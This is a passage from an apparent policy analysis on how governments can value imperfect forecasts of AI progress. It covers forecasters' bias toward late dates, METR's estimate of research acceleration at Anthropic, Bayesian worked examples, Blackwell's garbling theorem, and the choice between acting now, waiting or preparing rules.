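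| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last result still needs formal validation, which could take years. It concerns one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

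Todd was assessing his own work and chose which forecasts to discuss, though he does report contrary results. His revenue forecast for 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities and revenue would grow, but they were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar miss in a survey that asked experts about AI models' 80 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, the nonprofit that developed the measure and tests AI systems, published a result of 3.1 hours.

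Bold public predictions seem to err in the opposite direction. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions. Only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were all too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the most prominent claims, and predictions of little change rarely attract attention. A government should worry about dates that are too late if it gets its forecasts from panels, and too early if it gets them from headlines.

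*AI 2027* did better than most forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their group's own scenario that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and found that progress had been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. An earlier grading had put the figure at 65 percent, and a critic writing at Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's measured effect on the speed of research had reached only 17 percent of the prediction. In November, the group concluded from new evidence that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change suggests that forecasters still measure the effect poorly, even if it did grow quickly.

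### What to do about a consistent bias

Scott Alexander discussed these misses on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2026, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute. Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasting method. AI's abilities in mathematics, programming and other fields tend to improve together, so a forecaster who underestimates one will underestimate the rest, and all these errors may amount to a single piece of bad luck. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual technique, starting from how often something happened in the past and adjusting a little, works badly for AI.

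The researchers' survey supports the second view. Their forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters were using all the evidence, their revisions shouldn't keep going in the same direction, although different people answered each time. Todd also identifies a specific cause in his own forecasts. AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed on the faster trend, but early in 2025 many of his forecasts assumed a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

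A policymaker who relies on biased forecasts may gain more from correcting the bias than from narrowing the spread. Suppose the fast world is one where a dangerous capability arrives before 2030, and a panel's forecast of the arrival date is a bell curve centred on 2036 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of six years. The dates are invented, and the costs are those of the running example.

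| Timeline | Centre | Standard deviation | Probability of arrival before 2030 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's forecast | 2036 | 6 years | 0.16 | Wait |
| Narrower, with the same centre | 2036 | 3 years | 0.02 | Wait |
| Three years earlier, to correct a bias | 2033 | 6 years | 0.31 | Rules now |

If panels like this one give dates that are three years too late, the expected cost is 31 for waiting and 20 for rules, so correcting for this is worth 11. Narrowing the forecast around 2036 is worth nothing and only makes the policymaker more confident in the wrong choice.

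The policymaker might also correct a bias that no longer exists. The true probability would then be 0.16, and imposing rules would cost 20 when waiting would have cost 16, a loss of 4. Since failing to correct a real bias costs 11, the correction is worthwhile if the chance that the bias persists is more than about 27%. This threshold depends on the low cost of rules compared with the harm, and a policymaker considering a much more expensive measure would need better evidence of bias.

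Forecasters may also have corrected some of the bias already. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. Anyone who moves the November forecast another few years earlier because past forecasts underestimated progress may be counting the same evidence twice.

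### How far the range could shrink

New evidence can narrow a timeline only to the extent that it can move it. For a forecaster who uses evidence correctly,

Variance now = average variance after the evidence + variance of the revised expected date

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The middle half of the panel's distribution runs from 2039 to 2065, and a bell curve that wide has a standard deviation of about 19 years. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the AI researchers' date moved by five years. If a year of evidence typically moves the expected date by that much, the standard deviation falls from 19 to √(19² − 5²), or about 18.3 years. Even a typical move of ten years would leave it at about 16.

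Getting experts to agree would help more, but the gain would be limited. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that means half the variance, complete agreement would reduce the standard deviation by 29 percent, provided nobody became more certain just because others agreed. Complete agreement is unlikely, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Few of the field's long-range forecasts have come due, so there is also little basis for deciding who is right.

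The range may even grow in any one year. When a reader asked whether the 2026 data would make the arrival date of an automated coder less uncertain, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. But if progress were slower than expected, the forecast could become less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

New evidence can greatly change the probability of arrival before some near date, even if the overall range barely shrinks. This happened in November 2026, after METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier,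 the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large at less than 4 percent. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up drops to 1.4 times when METR counts every developer's models.

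In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (TheZvi), Mowshowitz argued that the news should have surprised people less, because the companies had been describing a similar pace for months. He thought anyone who made a large revision had probably been ignoring them. If he is right, part of the jump in forecasts was a late correction that policymakers could have made earlier just by listening to the companies.

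### Obstacles to better measurement

Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. So some of the best evidence about AI progress may be dangerous to publish, and a government that wanted it would probably need confidential access.

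Even with access, the data can be hard to interpret. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has promised to take extra security measures by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. The company said in August 2026 that its models hadn't reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. A government that plans to wait for a warning sign may therefore find that even people who have seen the private data disagree about whether the sign has appeared.

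Public tests have a different problem. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because the best models score close to the maximum, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Some also become less useful when the questions leak into training data. The time horizon was supposed to avoid a fixed maximum, since researchers can always add longer tasks, but long tasks are expensive to build. By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

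The time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be only four times longer. On typical work inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Nobody knows how long the horizon must be for AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland and colleagues therefore now rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers' work. But their estimates of the speedup draw partly on surveys of AI company employees, who may well overestimate it.

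Politics may be harder still to forecast. In December 2026, Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and that AI assistants would be everywhere by 2026. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, which mostly didn't happen. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but China hasn't merged its AI companies' efforts as predicted. Nardo's evidence is two scenarios from overlapping authors, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general. It is plausible that politics is harder to forecast, though, because a forecaster can extend a trend in test scores but has no such trend for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or race.

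The AI Futures Project avoids this difficulty by forecasting what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. That suits a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because it needs to know what would happen if it didn't. But a labour ministry planning retraining courses needs a forecast of what will actually happen, including the chance that another government or the companies themselves will slow development.

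### What better forecasts would cost

METR's study shows that an informative measurement can be cheap. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, including overheads, that is about $265,000. This excludes the time of Anthropic's employees and the computing power the company provided. The study also needed Anthropic's permission, which is harder to obtain than staff or computing power.

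Surveys and panels take longer. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, got 1,580 usable responses, and took more than 18 months to publish them. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its panel's results much faster and asks many of the same people again, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question about AI's impact nine months apart, 74 percent stayed within one point of their original answer on a ten-point scale.

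*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends funding tests whose questions stay secret or change every month, independent checks of influential forecasting models, and better tracking of how much AI research AI does. RAND, a US policy research organisation, published the review. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of researchers, who checked it and corrected errors in citations and facts. It is not a systematic review, so its recommendations are best read as informed judgement. The authors think annual assessments are too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. More frequent assessments would cost more.

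AI is making ordinary forecasts much cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but specialised AI systems now do as well or better on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. A perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who always said 50 percent would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Start-ups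 are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, which builds such systems, has already worked for the British government.

Policymakers often need answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a serious accident is if the government imposes rules. About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

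A correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead. Governments are more likely to impose rules when they see danger coming, so accidents might be more common after rules even if the rules prevent some of them. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can replay the game from the same point with a single change and compare the forecast with what the change did, which is impossible with a real law.

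AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The institute's experts told Alexander that when an AI forecaster is told to assume fast progress, it just gives higher numbers on every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply.

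## Valuing a forecast that may be wrong

Perfect information is worth 14 in the running example, but AI forecasters have often been wrong. The value of a forecast that is sometimes wrong is called the value of imperfect information.

Suppose a research team offers to study the question and report one of two messages: an alarm if the world looks fast, or an all-clear if it looks slow. The policymaker can value the study in four steps:

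1. Estimate how often the team would send each message in each world.
2. Use Bayes' rule to find the probability of the fast world after each message.
3. Find the best option after each message, and its expected cost.
4. Average those costs, weighting each by the probability of its message, and subtract the result from the expected cost without the study.

Bayes' rule, for the alarm, is

P(fast | alarm) = P(fast) · P(alarm | fast) / P(alarm)

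Suppose the team is right 80 percent of the time in both worlds. The probability of an alarm is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, where the first term is correct alarms and the second is false ones. After an alarm, the probability of the fast world is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. After an all-clear, it is 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10.

| Message | Probability of the message | Probability of the fast world afterwards | Expected cost of rules now | Expected cost of waiting | Best option |
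|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.38 | 0.63 | 20 | 63 | Rules now |
| All-clear | 0.62 | 0.10 | 20 | 9.7 | Wait |

The expected cost with the study is 0.38 × 20 + 0.62 × 9.7 = 13.6. Without it, the cost is 20, so the study is worth 6.4, a little under half the value of perfect information.

All of this comes from the all-clear, because the government would impose rules anyway after an alarm. A correct all-clear saves the 20 that rules would have cost. A false one leads the government to wait in the fast world and lose 100 instead of 20, which is 80 more. Putting these together gives the same answer:

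Value = 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 80 = 11.2 − 4.8 = 6.4

For AI, the first of the four steps is the hardest. Weather forecasters can count their errors because the events they forecast recur. *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products* (Thornes and Stephenson, 2001) uses road temperature forecasts for one site on an English motorway, where the surface fell to 5°C or below on 77 nights in a single winter. The same dangerous AI capability won't arrive dozens of times, so a government has to guess the 80 percent from the team's record on other questions, mostly shorter-range ones, and the guess could be well off.

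### Why a little information can be worth nothing

If the team is right only 60 percent of the time, the probability of the fast world is 0.39 after an alarm and 0.22 after an all-clear. Both are above the threshold of 0.2, so the government imposes rules either way, and the study is worth nothing.

How accurate does the team have to be? Call its accuracy r. The all-clear changes the decision only if it brings the probability of the fast world below 0.2, so the break-even accuracy solves

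0.3(1 − r) / [0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r] = 0.2

This simplifies to 0.24(1 − r) = 0.14r, so r = 0.24/0.38, or about 63 percent. Above that level, the study is worth 38r − 24. Raising its accuracy from 50 to 60 percent therefore adds nothing, but raising it from 60 to 70 percent adds 2.6, and from 70 to 80 percent adds another 3.8.

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions. The number of states and messages must be finite. As information increases from zero, the probability of each message in each state must change smoothly. The best decision after each message must also change continuously, starting from the single decision the policymaker would take without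 information.

The reason is fairly simple. Let q(m | s) be the probability of message m in state s, and q′(m | s) the rate at which it changes as the first bit of information arrives. With almost no information, the policymaker still chooses a₀ or something very close to it, so the expected cost changes at the rate

Σₛ p(s) · C(a₀, s) · Σₘ q′(m | s) = 0

The inner sum is zero because the message probabilities must add up to one, so some can rise only if others fall. If the policymaker responds to every message the same way, it doesn't matter which one arrives. Small adjustments to the decision don't help at first either, because a₀ was the best choice under the prior.

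If information is ever useful, its value must therefore rise faster at some later point. Chade and Schlee note that buyers facing a fixed price per unit of information won't buy small amounts, and that their demand will jump when the price falls far enough. A government in this position could spend its whole forecasting budget on weak studies that are each worth nothing alone. Weak studies can still have value together if their errors are independent. Two such 60 percent studies are together worth 1.2, because if both end in an all-clear, the probability of the fast world falls to 0.16, which is low enough to make waiting the better option.

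### When a little information does have value

The value of a forecast depends heavily on the decision it informs. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) distinguishes three cases, using insurance as an example. For someone confident they don't need insurance, slightly bad news changes nothing. For someone who can't decide whether to buy it, the same news settles the question and is worth the most. Someone who already has insurance can use the news to adjust their amount of cover, which helps a little.

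The next table applies this to three governments choosing AI rules. The first is from the running example. The second has a prior of exactly 0.2, so rules and waiting are equally good options for it. The third can choose any strictness x from 0 to 1. Rules of strictness x cost 20x² in either world and reduce the harm in the fast world to 100(1 − x)². Without a study, the third government's best choice is x = 0.6.

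| Accuracy of the study | Value with two options, prior 0.3 | Value with two options, prior 0.2 | Value with adjustable strictness, prior 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0 | 3.2 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 14 | 16 | 7 |

For the undecided government, each percentage point of forecast accuracy above 50 is worth 0.32. Radner and Stiglitz's result does not hold here because two options tie for best under the government's prior, so the slightest evidence makes it switch from one to the other.

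For the government with adjustable rules, doubling the margin over a coin toss from 5 points to 10 roughly quadruples the value. Whether the marginal value is zero for this government depends on how information is measured. De Lara and Gossner consider evidence that arrives steadily but with random noise. The typical change in belief then grows with the square root of observation time, so its square grows in proportion to time. Measured per day of observation, information has positive value from the first day for a government that can adjust its rules, but still has none at first for a government far from its threshold.

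Rare but decisive news is another exception. Suppose an investigation has a 5 percent chance of proving that the world is slow if it is, and otherwise finds nothing. It would rarely change the government's mind, yet it is worth 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.7. If the chance were only 1 percent, it would still be worth 0.14. Chade and Schlee use a similar example to show where the theorem's conditions fail. They fail here because the proof, however rare, makes the government certain when it arrives.

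Researchers can also design studies to produce this pattern. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proves that even the first small amount of information has positive value if someone always chooses the study most useful for the decision among those that provide that amount. In the running example, the 60 percent study removes about 2.8 percent of the policymaker's uncertainty, by the entropy measure used in *Conditional Trees*. Another study might remove the same share with an 8 percent chance of lowering the probability of the fast world to 0.05 and a 92 percent chance of raising it to about 0.32. That study is worth 0.08 × (20 − 5) = 1.2, while the 60 percent study is worth nothing.

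A real research team can't choose freely among all possible studies, so Whitmeyer's result is best read as an upper limit. But it suggests that a government with a small budget should ask for research that could strongly contradict its current plan, even if it probably won't.

### When one forecast is better for everyone

Different governments have different priors, costs and options, and a funder may want a forecast that serves all of them. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker. He proved the result for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Others had already proved a more general version for a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

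By Blackwell's theorem, forecast A is at least as good as forecast B for everyone if and only if someone could produce B from A by adding random errors. Economists call B a garbling of A. The 60 percent study is a garbling of the 80 percent study, because reversing the 80 percent study's answer at random one time in three would make it right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Anyone who has the 80 percent study can therefore imitate the 60 percent study, so they can't be worse off with the 80 percent study.

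Leaving out detail is also a form of garbling. Suppose a study will put the probability of the fast world at 0.7, 0.3 or 0.05, with chances of 25, 35 and 40 percent respectively. If the team reports the number, the government waits only at 0.05, and the study is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6. If the team reports only whether the fast world is more likely than not, "unlikely" could mean either 0.3 or 0.05. Their average, weighted by their chances, is 0.17, so the government waits in both cases and the study is worth only 2.5. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* makes the same point about weather forecasting, where a forecaster can't choose the right cut-off without knowing the user's decision threshold. AI forecasters who write for many governments should therefore publish probabilities.

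Blackwell gives a simple test for comparing yes-or-no forecasts of two states. The better forecast's alarm must raise the probability of fast progress at least as much as the other's, and its all-clear must lower it at least as much. In many pairs, neither forecast passes. Suppose a second, more alarmist team raises an alarm in 95 percent of worlds where progress is fast, but also in 35 percent of worlds where it is slow.

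| | First team | Alarmist team |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the fast world | 80% | 95% |
| Alarms in the slow world | 20% | 35% |
| Probability of the fast world after an alarm | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Probability of the fast world after an all-clear | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Value if rules cost 20 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Value if rules cost 50 | 5 | 2 |

The alarmist team's all-clear is more convincing than the first team's, but its alarm is less convincing. A government whose rules cost 20 will wait only if it gets a reliable all-clear, so it should hire the alarmist team. A government whose rules cost 50 would wait without a forecast and will act only on a convincing alarm, so it should hire the first team.

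The same thing happens with real forecasts. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares a single run of a weather model with an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions that is used to estimate probabilities. In its example, most users gained more from the ensemble when forecasting one day ahead. The exceptions were users whose potential loss was about two to five times the cost of protecting against it. The loss in the running example is five times the cost, at the top of that range.

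Forecasts become even harder to rank when there are more than two states. Blackwell's 1951 paper includes an example with three, which could be worlds with slow, medium and fast AI progress. One forecaster never raises an alarm in the slow world, does so half the time in the medium world, and always does in the fast world. Another raises alarms 49, 50 and 52 percent of the time in those worlds, respectively, which provides almost no information. But the first forecaster isn't better for everyone. If the three worlds are equally likely, the first forecaster's messages leave the probability of the medium world at exactly one third, so they can't help a policymaker decide on a policy that is beneficial only in that world. The second forecaster's messages change that probability very slightly, which could be enough for someone who was undecided about the policy.

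*Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's test "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) also proposes a ranking that covers some pairs Blackwell's leaves out. Unlike Blackwell's, these rankings can't guarantee that every decision-maker with a known prior will agree. A single government would find it easier to put its own costs and prior into the four steps.

### Overconfident forecasts

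So far the policymaker has known how accurate the forecast is. A forecast can have negative value if the policymaker overestimates its accuracy. Suppose the team claims to be right 80 percent of the time but is right only 60 percent. A policymaker who believes the claim waits after an all-clear, even though the true probability of the fast world is then 0.22 and rules would be better. By the formula 38r − 24, following the team's advice is worth 38 × 0.6 − 24 = −1.2. If the team is no better than a coin toss, following its advice is worth −5. In either case the policymaker expected to gain 6.4, and may have paid for the study on that basis.

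In the running example, only an overconfident all-clear can do this damage, since the government imposes rules after an alarm anyway. If the government instead starts with a 0.05 probability of the fast world and plans to wait, the danger is an overconfident alarm. When a team claims 90 percent accuracy, its alarm appears to raise that probability to 0.32, which is high enough for the government to impose rules, and the government expects the study to be worth 1.7. If the team's true accuracy is 60 percent, the study makes the government worse off by 5.2 on average, mostly because it regulates in response to false alarms.

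Policymakers rarely know whether a forecast is as accurate as claimed, but they can include that doubt in the calculation. In the running example, the value of following the advice rises linearly with accuracy, so only the average accuracy matters. If the team is equally likely to be right 80 percent or 50 percent of the time, the average is 65 percent and the study is worth 0.7. The policymaker should follow the all-clear only if there is at least a 44 percent chance that the claim of 80 percent is true.

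A policymaker with a long enough record of past forecasts can use it to correct new ones. Richardson recommends replacing each unreliable probability with how often the event happened when that probability was forecast. Long-range AI forecasts don't yet have a record like this, so any correction has to rest partly on judgement.

Treating a single best guess as certain is a common form of the same mistake. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) found that users did worse by following its most detailed single forecast than by relying on long-run averages when protection was either very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss. A minister who plans around one median date for AGI runs a similar risk.

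### Counting the same evidence twice

Two forecasts that agree are stronger evidence than one only if one could be wrong when the other is right. If the teams behind the two 60 percent studies used the same data and always reach the same conclusion, the second study adds nothing, and the probability of the fast world after two all-clears is still 0.22. A policymaker who treats the studies as independent calculates a probability of 0.16 and waits. Using the pair this way loses 1.2, although the policymaker expects it to gain 1.2.

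Most pairs of forecasts fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this in general and found that a group of related sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, often a surprisingly small one. The simplest case has n equally accurate estimates of a number, where the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). Averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

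n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 1.25.

AI forecasts are likely to have highly correlated errors because many use the same few measurements, such as METR's time horizons. If METR overestimates how much AI speeds up research, everyone who relies on its estimate will be wrong in the same direction. Before treating a second forecast as confirmation of the first, a policymaker should ask what new evidence it uses. A less accurate forecast from different data may be worth more than another good one from the same data.

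### Accuracy scores

The most accurate forecaster may not be the most useful, though funders often choose forecasters by their accuracy. The next table compares the two teams above with a third that never raises a false alarm but catches only 40 percent of fast worlds.

| Forecaster | Share of fast worlds caught | Share of slow worlds with a false alarm | Overall accuracy | Value in the running example |
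|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious team | 40% | 0% | 82% | 0 |
| First team | 80% | 20% | 80% | 6.4 |
| Alarmist team | 95% | 35% | 74% | 7.9 |
| Someone who always says "slow" | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0 |

Here, ranking the three teams by accuracy gives the reverse of ranking them by value. Overall accuracy counts every error equally, but in this decision the loss is 80 for missing a fast world and 20 for a false alarm. The cautious team misses so many fast worlds that the probability of one is still 0.205 after its all-clear, just above the threshold.

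The last row shows that a forecaster can also score fairly well just because the usual outcome is easy to guess. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is very accurate but almost useless. An AI forecaster could earn a similar record by predicting every month that no law will ban AI.

More sophisticated scores can also understate a forecast's value to some users. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over always giving the long-run average. Richardson explains that it equals the overall value of the forecasts to a group of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to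 1. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2 percent of occasions, the skill score was only 0.06, yet the users who benefited most got about 60 percent of the value of a perfect forecast. Those users had low thresholds. A government worried about an unlikely AI disaster also has a low threshold, so it could easily reject a useful forecaster because of a low Brier skill score.

A government can instead score forecasters by the losses their errors would cause it. In the running example, it would give a forecaster 80 penalty points for every missed fast world and 20 for every false alarm, and prefer the one with the lowest average. The averages are 6.1 for the alarmist team, 7.6 for the first team and 14.4 for the cautious one. Always imposing rules, without a forecast, would average 14.

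## Timing of rules: act now, wait or prepare

So far, the government in the running example has made a single, final decision. A real government can also wait to decide until it knows more, and it can spend money now so that a later decision takes effect sooner. Both options reduce what it should pay for a forecast today.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice between acting now and waiting an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while good evidence about their risks takes time to gather. Policymakers who act early may adopt rules that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprotected.

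The dilemma is worse because a new law can take years to apply. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. On the same timeline, a law proposed at the end of 2026 would begin to apply in early 2031.

Whether the government is in the fast world also depends on its lead time. If a dangerous capability arrives in three years, a government that needs four years to impose rules is in the fast world, while one that needs six months has plenty of time.

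### Preparation as a third option

Before a government decides whether to impose rules, it can shorten the time it would need to put them into effect. It can draft the rules, pass a law that lets an agency activate them, hire people who can test models, and arrange access to developers' systems. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares spending of this kind to insurance. It discusses one version, Hadfield and Clark's proposal that governments license private regulators, who would build the skills to enforce rules quickly.

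Suppose preparation costs 4 in either world. In the slow world the government spends nothing more. In the fast world it recognises that progress is fast and activates the rules at the usual cost of 20, but loses another 10 because some harm occurs before they take effect.

| | Cost in the fast world (probability 0.3) | Cost in the slow world (probability 0.7) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
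| Wait | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Prepare | 34 | 4 | 13 |
| Best option in each world, with perfect information | 20 | 0 | 6 |

If p is the probability of the fast world, preparing has an expected cost of 4 + 30p. Preparing is better than waiting when p is above 4/70 (about 0.06) and better than imposing rules when p is below 16/30 (about 0.53).

Disagreements about the prior therefore matter much less. A policymaker who could only place p between 0.1 and 0.5 had no clear choice between waiting and imposing rules when those were the only options, but preparing is best across that whole range. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggested probabilities of about 0.5 and 0.02. If a policymaker takes a weighted average of the two, preparing is justified when the AI Futures Project gets more than about 8 percent of the weight, and no weighting justifies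 imposing rules now.

A perfect forecast is now worth 13 − 6 = 7, half of what it was worth before. The forecast that is right 80 percent of the time loses a larger share of its value, falling from 6.4 to 1.1. After an all-clear, the fast world still has a probability of 0.10, so the government prepares, as it would have without the forecast. After an alarm, the probability is 0.63, and imposing rules immediately costs 20, while preparing would cost about 23. The forecast saves about 3 in the 38 percent of cases where the team raises an alarm.

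All of this forecast's value used to come from the all-clear, and now all of it comes from the alarm. That changes which forecasters the government should hire:

| Forecaster | Value without preparation | Value with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious team (catches 40% of fast worlds, no false alarms) | 0 | 1.7 |
| First team (right 80% of the time in both worlds) | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Alarmist team (catches 95% of fast worlds, false alarms in 35% of slow ones) | 7.9 | 0.9 |

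A government that has prepared can tolerate a forecast that misses fast AI progress, because it can still respond when that progress begins. A government should skip preparation and impose rules immediately only if the alarm is very convincing, as the cautious team's alarms are.

### Monitoring and pre-agreed triggers

A perfect forecast was worth 14 without preparation. Preparation alone captures 7 of that by lowering the expected cost from 20 to 13. The cost falls because the government pays for the rules only in the fast world, once it can see that the fast world has begun. Monitoring therefore partly replaces forecasting.

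This depends on recognising the fast world in time. Let q be the probability that the government does. If it fails, it loses the 4 it spent on preparation and suffers the full harm of 100. The expected cost of preparing is then

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × [34q + 104(1 − q)] = 34 − 21q

| Chance of recognising the fast world in time | Expected cost of preparing | Best option without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of the 80% forecast |
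|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | Prepare | 7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 15.1 | Prepare | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 17.2 | Prepare | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 23.5 | Rules now | 14 | 6.4 |

If the chance of timely recognition is below two-thirds, the government should impose rules now, and a perfect forecast is worth 14 again. If that chance is 80 percent, making recognition certain would be worth 4.2 and obtaining the 80 percent forecast 4.5. Doing both would be worth only 5.3, because each reduces the need for the other.

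Monitoring can also raise false alarms, and activating the rules in a slow world wastes 20. If monitoring is right 80 percent of the time in both worlds, preparing has an expected cost of 20, the same as imposing rules now. A forecast with the same accuracy is worth 6.4 to a government choosing between rules and waiting, because it arrives early enough to avoid both the cost of preparation and the harm that occurs while the rules take effect. Monitoring therefore has to be more accurate than forecasting to be equally useful. It often should be, since it's usually easier to see what AI can do today than to predict what it will do in three years.

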